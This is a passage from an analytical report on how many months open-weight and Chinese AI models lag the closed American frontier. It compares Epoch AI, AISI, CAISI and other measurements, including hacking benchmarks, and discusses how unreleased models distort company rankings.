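| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber ECI, an index of hacking benchmarks | It scores where the closed frontier stood earlier | 6 to 7 months |

### Sixteen months behind, or one

The two studies cover much of the same period, because Epoch's 2025 average goes back to January 2023. Differences in how they measured the lag must therefore account for a good part of the table's apparent steep fall from a year in 2024 to 3.5 months in 2025.

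Estimates of how far Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, lagged behind closed models vary widely. According to TIME, it matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. But Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model at the time, which was only a month old.

Both figures can be right, because the closed frontier had barely moved. On the ECI it rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Open-weight developers needed more than a year to reach that plateau, and once there they were almost level with the leaders. The 16 months are GPT-4's forward-looking lag, and the one month is Llama's backward-looking lag on its release day. (On the ECI, the wait for a match with GPT-4 was about 14 months, since Epoch counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with a score of 125.)

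### A clock for every score

The LessWrong analysis measures the lag between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open-weight model passing the same score. On most benchmarks, these score thresholds are 5 percentage points apart. The 17 benchmarks produced about 110 usable lags.

The 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and R1 comes from several of these clocks. The analysis plots it at January 2025, when DeepSeek closed the lead, but it could also be plotted at September 2024, when OpenAI opened it.

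The trend depends on whether we date each lag by the closed model's release or the open-weight model's. Suppose we used the closed model's release and drew the graph at the end of August. A closed model from June could contribute only lags of less than three months, because longer ones would not have ended yet. The most recent part of the graph would include only short lags, and the lag would seem to shrink even if nothing had changed. Dating each lag by the open-weight release avoids this, so recent lags are comparable with older ones.

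The method still tends to give longer lags than a comparison of the newest models would. Take the invented leader that scores 100 in January, 110 in April and 120 in July, and suppose its follower stays at 98 until it releases a model that scores 114 in October. The new model passes the thresholds at 100, 105 and 110. The leader reached the first in January, nine months earlier, and the other two in April, six months earlier. The analysis counts only one of the two six-month lags, because the same pair of models produced both. The average lag is therefore 7.5 months, although the new model is only three to six months behind.

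Something like this happened with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to pass a threshold that a closed model had passed about ten months earlier, so it produced a data point of about ten months even though it was less than ten months behind the frontier. The analysis is therefore best read as a measure of how long an advance remains exclusive to closed models.

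Incomplete testing is a bigger practical problem. If nobody ran the first capable open-weight model on a benchmark, the lag is measured to a later model that was tested, and comes out too long. For each threshold, the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would probably have reached it first, and rejected the data point if so. The people running the study overruled it several times, always to restore a data point it had rejected.

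The lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, but on both sets it was shortest around R1's release and has grown since. Because the pattern appears in two separate sets of benchmarks, a quirk of one benchmark is unlikely to explain it. An error that affects both sets still could, such as testers trying more closed models than open ones.

A 2025 analysis, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, looked only at WeirdML, the private machine-learning benchmark on which Epoch found no acceleration. R1 matched the advance made by OpenAI's first reasoning models in 4.3 months on some other benchmarks, but it did not catch up with them on WeirdML, and neither had any other open-weight model 11 months after o1-preview came out.

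### Why do private benchmarks show a longer lag?

Open-weight developers may train harder for public tests, which is the explanation that most favours the private figures. They may leave test questions in their training data or adjust their models until the scores improve. Closed developers can do this too, so it distorts the lag only if open-weight developers do it more, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that they do. If so, the lag measured on public benchmarks is too short. The lag on private benchmarks may also be too short, since developers can train for the kind of task a private benchmark contains without seeing its questions.

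Closed companies probably also have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. This would be a real advantage rather than a measurement error. A benchmark that resembles the public ones would miss much of it, so the lag in everyday work could be longer than even the private tests show. The LessWrong analysis offers this as speculation that its data can't confirm.

Other biases make the lag measured on private tests too long. Testers don't want to send their questions to a model's developer, so they often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Bugs in these services can make a model perform slightly worse. Testers can compare several hosts, but a small loss of quality is hard to detect.

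Some closed developers may also have had an advantage on the private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the ARC tests have been run through companies' APIs, which exposes the questions to the model's developer. If that helped closed models pass thresholds sooner, the measured lags for open-weight models are too long.

Luck also biases the measured lag on both kinds of benchmark. The first model to pass a threshold has often had some luck, and a group with more models tested has more chances to be lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so luck tends to move the closed group's first pass earlier by more than it moves the open group's, which makes the lag look longer.

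Secrecy may also explain less of the difference than it seems to. Among the analysis's subject groups, reasoning had the longest lag, and all three of its benchmarks are private. Open-weight models might just be weaker at that sort of reasoning. The analysis gives more weight to secrecy, but it has too few benchmarks to separate the two explanations.

The public figure of 4 to 6 months is therefore probably too short, while the private figure of 8 to 10 could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI's furniture test put open-weight models about seven months behind, between the two figures. The test asks models about 60 photographs taken during the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture, and few developers are likely to have trained for it. The best scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so at that average pace seven months amounts to about 36 percentage points. However, the test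 is small and covers only one skill, so it is weak evidence about the gap in programming or mathematics.

### How far behind are they in hacking?

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block accounts and withdraw the model, but none of this is possible once people have downloaded the weights. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for cybersecurity defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before attackers get similar open-weight models without safeguards.

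AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. The easiest need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

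The range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other open-weight model AISI tested, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier in hacking even when new, so V4 Pro's lag on that test must be more than seven months.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. Results on the short tasks suggest a clear reduction since then, but GLM-5.2's seven-month lag on the simulated attack is within the old range. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

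AISI's lags may be slightly too long, because it ran the open-weight models through outside hosts and did not optimize its setup for them. It also gave all models the same token limit, regardless of price. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker on a fixed budget could give the open-weight model many more attempts, which would shorten the lag in practice.

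CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 as equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking and equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. A separate study, described in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, estimated time horizons for hacking tasks and found that Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the Cyber ECI, which adapts the method of the general index to about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. In October 2026 the leading open-weight model on this index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which lagged closed models by six to seven months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known weaknesses, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench,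 which requires a model to develop the attack itself. British and American government testers also found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

GLM-5.3's lag also depends on whether it is measured to the model's announcement or to the release of its weights. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced the model in August but held back the weights while it finished safety work. Someone comparing companies' skill should use the announcement date, while a defender worried about attackers running the model without safeguards should use the date the weights become available.

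Defenders can't tell from either lag how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which Epoch put about seven months ahead of the trend on the Cyber ECI when it appeared in April 2026. If open-weight developers repeated that jump after the usual six to seven months, they would reach Mythos Preview's level in October or November 2026, giving defenders about six months to prepare. If they instead followed the older trend six to seven months late, they would get there in May or June 2027, giving defenders more than a year. AISI likewise warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

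A model can also be dangerous while still well behind. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had produced working one-click attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The lag has probably shrunk over several years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) concluded from outside data that the lag had narrowed to between four and eight months over the previous two years. The studies have conflicting findings for the period since the start of 2025.

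On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds that open-weight models' lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the LessWrong analysis, the lag was smallest with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. DeepSeek released the two models 25 days apart, so the falling trend starts from a peak at almost the same time as the rising trend starts from a low.

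The peak looks doubtful because yaroslavvb's figure depends on treating V3 as no better than Claude 3 Opus, a model almost ten months older. In the ECI scores that Epoch published in October 2025, V3 was well ahead of Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to beat V3 had come out only 3.5 months before it. The Artificial Analysis index relies on hard tests that early models all score low on, and yaroslavvb warns that the order of models near the bottom is unreliable. Without that peak, the decline would probably be much gentler.

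The recent end of the series also understates the lag, because yaroslavvb counts from the nearest closed model at or above the open one, and only on days when a new open-weight model sets a record. On the index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which is 3.4 months older, but on CAISI's wider tests it matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2.

The low point in the lag is less of a measurement problem, but R1 was an unusually fast response to a new kind of model. A series that starts there is likely to rise afterwards even if the lag only returns to normal. Dborin's calculation on 18 benchmarks fits a return to normal better than steady growth, because the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months.

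Epoch's averages don't establish whether the lag has grown. The rise from 3.5 to 4 months is well within the first study's uncertainty interval, and the two studies used different rules for deciding when an open-weight model had caught up. Epoch also noted in 2025 that the latest lag in its data was probably overstated, because several new open-weight models did not yet have enough test results for a score.

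Individual releases allow a more consistent comparison. In Epoch's scores, the first closed model to score above Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months before it, and the first to score above Kimi K2.6 came out 5.0 months before it. For Kimi K3, the gap was 4.4 months counting to its announcement, or 4.9 months counting to the end of July, when Moonshot had promised to release the weights. These figures are weak evidence that open models are steadily catching up, because the 4.9-month gap is almost the same as K2.6's and the uncertainty in each model's score is larger than the differences between the gaps.

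AISI's short hacking tasks are the best evidence that the lag is still shrinking, but they cover only one field. For general ability, the lag most likely fell during 2023 and 2024, dipped briefly with R1, and has since stayed at around half a year.

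## How far behind American models are Chinese models?

Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American models since 2023, according to Epoch AI's comparison of their ECI scores. The lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months, and American developers built every model that led the index in that time. The data end in December 2025.

Epoch lists the models that had the highest score in their own country when they were released. It drops the first model on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because Epoch's scores begin in January 2023 and those two were probably not at the true frontier. For each later day, it measures the lag as it did in its study of open-weight models, but uses the simpler one-point rule to decide when two models are level.

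The 14-month lag began when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. No Chinese model beat its score until May 2024. The American frontier barely moved in those months, so the longest lag may not have been the largest capability gap. Epoch doesn't explain the four-month minimum, but two Chinese models would fit if the lag is measured from the release of the American model they matched. DeepSeek's R1 followed o1-preview by 4.3 months, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B followed the first preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by four months.

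The gap can also change quickly around its seven-month average. When Alibaba released that Qwen model on 25 July 2025, it scored 145.3, about 2 points below the American record. By 1 December, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had released four more leading models, which scored between 144.6 and 145.3. Gemini 3 Pro had by then raised the American record to 154.0, so the gap had grown to nearly 9 points in four months. At the end of December no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight and a half months old. Kimi K2.5 raised the Chinese record in January 2026.

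### The US government's evaluations

CAISI has tested several Chinese models since 2025. Its evaluations use different sets of benchmarks, and only some evaluations give a lag in months. The lag in the table for Kimi K2 Thinking is based on the models' release dates.

| Chinese model | Released | CAISI's finding | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | Not given |
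| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software engineering | More than 5 months in those fields |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in hacking | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 in hacking, far behind the newest American models | Not given |

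The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, announced the results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. In other subjects the gap was sometimes tiny. On MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 89.8%.

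CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. CAISI's published scores suggest a somewhat larger improvement. On average across the eight benchmarks, V3.1 scored 13 percentage points below GPT-5, and K2 Thinking scored 9 points below. On one mathematics contest, K2 Thinking scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 92%. In hacking and software engineering, however, K2 Thinking did worse than Anthropic's Opus 4, which had come out more than five months earlier.

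GLM-5.2 came after V4 Pro. Its developer, Z.ai, claimed that its coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) disputes this based on PortBench, the private test of rewriting software tools. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the V4 Pro evaluation. On GPQA Diamond, a public science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%.

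The drop in CAISI's estimate of the lag, from eight months in April to six in June, is weak evidence that the lag shrank, because the two Chinese models it evaluated, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, have nearly the same scores. On seven of the eight benchmarks used to test both, they are within about two percentage points of each other, and V4 Pro is ahead on two of those seven. GLM-5.2 is clearly better only on the hacking challenges, with 39% against an estimated 32%. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, two models that OpenAI released four months apart.

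A change in the tests probably explains part of the two-month difference. The benchmarks that CAISI lists for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro did badly. Abstract reasoning made up a fifth of the earlier rating. CAISI also added a hacking test, ExploitBench, on which V4 Pro was never tested. Without ratings for both models on the same tests, we can't tell how much of the difference is progress.

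### Kimi K3, first in web design and far behind in hacking

Kimi K3 shows how misleading a single test can be. scaling01 noted that it took first place in July 2026 on WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages. A week after K3 was announced, the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder.

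The testers also gave K3 the simulated company-network attack that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best two American models did so in six and seven. On both tests, K3 was the strongest open-weight model but far behind the best closed models.

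CAISI combined each model's hacking results into one rating. K3's rating comes entirely from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the other models' ratings come from more tasks in several areas of hacking. CAISI therefore gives K3 a wider margin of error. That margin presumably reflects the small number of tasks, and it can't show whether K3 would have done better at other kinds of hacking. K3 might have, because in Z.ai's own results GLM-5.3 compared better with American models on CyberGym than on ExploitBench.

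Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable between reports. In CAISI's report of 8 July, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the best American model tested, scored 57.2%. In the joint report two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, although the model hadn't changed. K3's 32% is therefore comparable with the 24% and 76% in the joint report, but not with the 57% in the earlier one. The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so those models' scores reflect more capability than ordinary customers can get from them.

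A model can top the web-design ranking if voters only slightly prefer its pages, but the hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, has a fixed standard that K3 mostly failed to meet. On the broader ECI, K3 was about five months behind at its release.

### Does CAISI have an interest in the result?

The Decoder wrote of the V4 Pro evaluation that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". There are grounds for this suspicion, since CAISI would find it awkward to report that China had caught up. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, and Donald Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published its first evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

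CAISI says it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite", which is a good answer to the charge that it picked the tests on which V4 Pro did badly. DeepSeek can't say the same, because it selected the benchmarks for its own report. But CAISI still decides what goes into the suite, and two of the suite's five subjects were hacking and software engineering, in which American models have a large lead. CAISI can also revise the suite between evaluations, as it did before evaluating GLM-5.2. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, because CAISI hasn't published it.

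Several of CAISI's findings and methods would be unusual in propaganda. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It gave GLM-5.2 a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without that prompt the scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks to check that it was running the model properly.

Testers outside the US government have reported similar results. AISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and Epoch's seven-month average falls between CAISI's two overall lags of six and eight months. Any political influence on CAISI's work is easier to see in the announcements than in the measurements.

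### Where the "nine months" came from

In late November 2026 several news reports put the Chinese lag at up to nine months. The number comes from an article of 25 November in The Information, a technology publication. The South Korean broadcaster SBS summarised it in *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체* (the quotation in the title means "We are finished"). One source said that people at DeepSeek had estimated that a complete end to distillation from American models could increase the lag to nine months, from three to six months at present.

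The nine-month lag was a forecast from inside one company, passed on by one person. Nobody had measured it, and it had not fully happened yet. Two days later, Tom's Hardware put the number in its headline as a lag that Chinese models "may" reach.

The starting point of three to six months is also rather short. Tom's Hardware attributes the same range to Mozilla, which applied it to open-weight models in September. DeepSeek had used it for V4 Pro in April, when CAISI found a lag of eight months. DeepSeek's forecast implies that losing distillation would add three to six months to the lag. A lag of six or seven months would then become nine to 13.

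According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Such a delay would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as K3 was. If Moonshot were China's only leading developer and every release arrived five months behind, the lag would grow from five months to 11 between six-monthly releases, and average eight. With a release every 12 months, it would grow to 17 and average 11. Releases from other Chinese developers would shorten the wait, so the real effect should be smaller.

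Estimates of the actual lag in late 2026 were lower than nine months. 80,000 Hours reported that the best Chinese models scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk estimated six to seven months, although its author would add two more months for models that American companies have built but not released. These two figures add little independent support for Epoch's, because ChinaTalk relies on Epoch's average and 80,000 Hours may use the same index.

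China looks much further behind in the newest scores on the Artificial Analysis index. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap had apparently grown from 3 points to 18 in a little over four months.

Most of that comparison is invalid, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between. K3.1 Pro scores 10 points lower than K3, even though it is Moonshot's newer model and presumably at least as good, so the scale must have changed. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models do slightly worse on some of the added benchmarks, such as one that tests how often a model makes things up. It also credits American developers with a jump in capability, so part of the increase may be real. Measuring how much would require scores for K3 and Fable 5 under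 the new method.

### Is China catching up?

Estimates published in 2026 conflicted. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, suggested after V4 Pro's release that the gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage gap had fallen to 6% in June. In August, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported a similar finding from another Bloomberg analysis, and by October China Daily put the gap at about 3%. The headlines about a nine-month gap appeared seven weeks later. By the same kind of arithmetic as the percentage estimates, 47 points against 65 is a gap of 28%.

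*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project for the research fellowship programme SPAR, compared the best American and Chinese models of February 2026 on three scales and found that the percentage lead varied nearly fivefold with the measure. The American lead was 6.8% on the Artificial Analysis index, 3 to 5% on the ECI and 1.4% on an IRT score that Donahue fitted only to independent test results.

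Donahue attributes the 1.4% figure to leaving out developers' own scores, which are on average 5 percentage points higher than those from independent testers. But the project found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers in how much they exaggerate. If both exaggerate equally, removing the exaggeration should lower both scores and leave the difference about the same. The small figure more likely comes from the choice of benchmarks or from the scale itself. Since each scale has its own zero, a fivefold range in percentages doesn't show a fivefold disagreement about how far apart the models are.

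All three scales rest on little data. Only 15 of several hundred benchmarks had enough results from more than one source to cross-check. SPAR concludes that the evidence doesn't support confident claims about the gap in either direction.

That seems right for the recent trend but too cautious for some other claims. The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones on every broad index of tasks with checkable answers, however the index combines them. The order is less certain when people vote for the answer they prefer. On Arena, American and Chinese models have swapped the lead several times since early 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Qian observes that people have kept saying China is catching up or winning regardless of the evaluations, partly because they suspect that benchmarks miss some Chinese advantage.

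The lag is also probably shorter than it was in early 2024, when it was approaching 14 months. Since the start of 2025, it has mostly been between four and nine months. All three of Donahue's measures show a smaller gap than in 2023.

The evidence for any trend since the beginning of 2025 is much weaker. The lag was about four months when R1 came out in January 2025, more than eight at the end of that year and about five when Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026. China appears to fall further behind during 2025 and then catch up by July 2026, but both changes mostly reflect the timing of a few releases.

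China may have halved its lag since early 2024 without getting any closer in capability, because American models have been improving faster. At the pace typical before reasoning models, they would gain 7 ECI points in 14 months, slightly less than they gain in seven months at the recent pace.

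## How long does the leading company stay ahead, and what do unreleased models hide?

One way to measure an AI company's lead is to count how long it lasts. In July 2026 Epoch AI did this for every model that had held the highest ECI score since March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 led for the second-longest time, 98 days. The 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 stayed in first place for a median of about seven weeks.

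In Epoch AI's September data, 17 models set a record after GPT-4, but the lead passed from one company to another only nine times, as OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times and takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition, but that figure is Epoch's count of models (not quite the same 17), not of changes between companies.

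| Company in first place | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | March to April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | November to December 2025 | 23 |
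| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | From June 2026 | 84 by 1 September |

OpenAI held first place about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. Its last three runs in first place each lasted six to seven months. In the most recent one, it set four records in a row, and each model led for only four to eight weeks.

A model's stay in first place can also be short when rival companies are far behind. Suppose two companies take turns setting a new record, one each month. Each model leads for a month, and neither company is ever more than about a month behind. If one company instead sets every monthly record while its nearest rival is a year behind, the median stay is still one month. A model's stay equals the rival's lag only if the leader releases nothing better before the rival catches up. This was the case for GPT-4, whose 352 days in first place were also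 its nearest rival's forward-looking lag.

Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, so a fraction of a point can decide first place. GPT-5 Pro, for example, took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.3 points. Epoch says several stays in first place would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Which model leads can depend on when Epoch last recalculated its index. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported, Epoch ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In the data for Epoch's July study, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points, and on those scores Fable 5 had never led. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.8 points. New benchmarks may have caused some of this, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven additions to the index in early July. The two models' uncertainty intervals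 overlap almost completely, so it would be fairer to call the models tied.

### How many months behind is each company?

A calculation with data up to February 2026 converts ECI scores into months, so it covers more companies than time in first place, which only measures those that have led. It puts the frontier's pace since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. A company's lag is the time since a straight trend line reached its best score. A negative lag means the company's best score was above the line.

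The table gives each company's smallest and largest lag in that calculation. The last column applies the same approach to Epoch AI's September data and its slightly slower trend line.

| Company | Range up to February 2026 | Best model on 1 September 2026 | Lag on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.2 to 7.1 months | Claude Fable 5 | 2.3 months |
| OpenAI | −1.6 to 5.7 months | GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.0 months |
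| Google DeepMind | −0.6 to 7.2 months | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.8 months |
| Alibaba | 3.3 to 10.0 months | Qwen 3.8 Max | 7.4 months |
| xAI | 1.0 to 11.5 months | Grok 4.6 | 7.7 months |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 to 11.9 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 8.5 months |
| Meta | 5.0 to 19.5 months | Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.5 months |
| Mistral | 4.6 to 17.8 months | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 19.2 months |

The ranges are wide mainly because a company's lag grows between releases and then drops suddenly. Google's largest and smallest lags both occurred in May 2024, when it went from 7.2 months behind the line to 0.6 ahead. Anthropic's both occurred in February 2025. The largest lag is therefore a company's position just before a release, and quoting it as the company's usual distance from the frontier would be misleading.

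A company can also have the best model on the market and still be behind the line. Anthropic held first place from June to September 2024 but by this calculation was never less than 1.2 months behind. Similarly, it had the highest score on 1 September 2026 but was 2.3 months behind, because the line had kept rising in the 12 weeks since Fable 5 came out. The gaps between companies are more informative than their distances from the line. Google was four and a half months behind Anthropic. OpenAI was about three weeks behind Anthropic, which is far too little to tell them apart given the uncertainty in the scores.

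Google's lag may reflect which models it has released more than what it can build. Gemini 3.7 Flash is one of its smaller models, and Epoch's September data include no Gemini Pro model released after February. A composite index may also underrate Anthropic, whose models tend to do better at programming than their overall scores predict.

### Three dates for Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company began using the first early version internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. It had first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its own systems. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it offered the model only to selected partners for cybersecurity work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, and Anthropic feared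 that attackers would use it to do the same.

Other customers first got an Anthropic model of about that level on 9 June, when the company released Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so Fable 5 was not simply a late release of Mythos Preview.

On 24 February the best public model was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9 in Epoch's July data. If Mythos Preview was already at its estimated score of 161, Anthropic had a hidden lead of about 5 points, or a little over four months of progress at the recent pace. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, the lead could have been anywhere from 2 to 10 points. It could also have been smaller if the February version was weaker than the final one, which Anthropic used for most of its published tests.

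A rival's lag behind Anthropic varies by up to 105 days depending on which of the three dates is used. The table shows this for OpenAI and for Chinese developers. For OpenAI, it uses 23 April, the release date of GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores just over 161. For Chinese developers, it uses 7 March 2027, when scaling01 forecasts that their trend line will reach 161.

| Date used for Anthropic | OpenAI | Chinese developers (forecast) |
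|---|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use | 1.9 months behind | 12.4 months behind |
| 7 April, release to partners | 0.5 months behind | 11.0 months behind |
| 9 June, release of Fable 5 | 1.5 months ahead | 8.9 months behind |

Whether OpenAI was ahead depends on the choice of date. The public record puts OpenAI in the lead continuously from December 2025 to June 2026 because Epoch's index has no score for Mythos Preview.

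What one company withholds has less effect on a comparison between countries. GPT-5.5 Pro gave the United States a public model at about the same level on 23 April, so counting only public releases would shorten the forecast Chinese lag to 10.4 months, not 8.9.

scaling01 used 7 April for two reasons. It isn't certain that the February version was the model that Anthropic described in April, and nobody outside the other companies knows when their models went into internal use. The second reason is the more important one, because using an internal date for one company and a release date for another distorts the comparison.

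### Delays on both sides

Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A follower finishes an equally good model in June and releases it in July. The public lag is three months, but the internal lag is five. In general,

public lag = internal lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

Here that is 5 + 1 − 3 = 3. The follower looks closer than it is if the leader waits longer to release, and further behind if the follower waits longer. If both wait equally long, the public lag is correct even though both release dates are late.

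Correcting only for the leader's delay would give a lead of six months, from January to July, which is a month too many. The 1.9-month figure in the first row of the table above also leaves out the follower's delay. If OpenAI had used GPT-5.5 Pro internally for six weeks before its release, the internal lag would be 16 days, the same as the lag from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GPT-5.5 Pro. If OpenAI had used it for more than 58 days, it would have had its model first.

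American companies probably wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models, and scaling01 thinks their more thorough safety testing could add another month to the Chinese lag. In July, scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the legal position on releasing them was unclear, and that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had presumably finished training. That was a guess, and we can't convert it into months without the same information about Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's author would add two months for unreleased American models, but that figure should be reduced by however long Chinese developers hold back their own.

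At 14 ECI points a year, each month by which the leader's delay exceeds the follower's hides about 1.2 points of the capability gap.

An earlier case shows that a delay in releasing a model can also make the leader appear to change when it has not. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's announcement of o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. Between those dates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place and held it for 16 days. If the o3 announced in December was as good as the version released in April, Google was never ahead of OpenAI's best model, and OpenAI's lead lasted 14 months without a break. However, the companies, including Google, may have had other unreleased models at the time.

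If the leading company cancelled a release, the model might never enter the public record, and the company's progress would look slower than it was. A rival could then take first place in the rankings while still behind, by releasing a model that was better than the leader's last public one but worse than the cancelled one.

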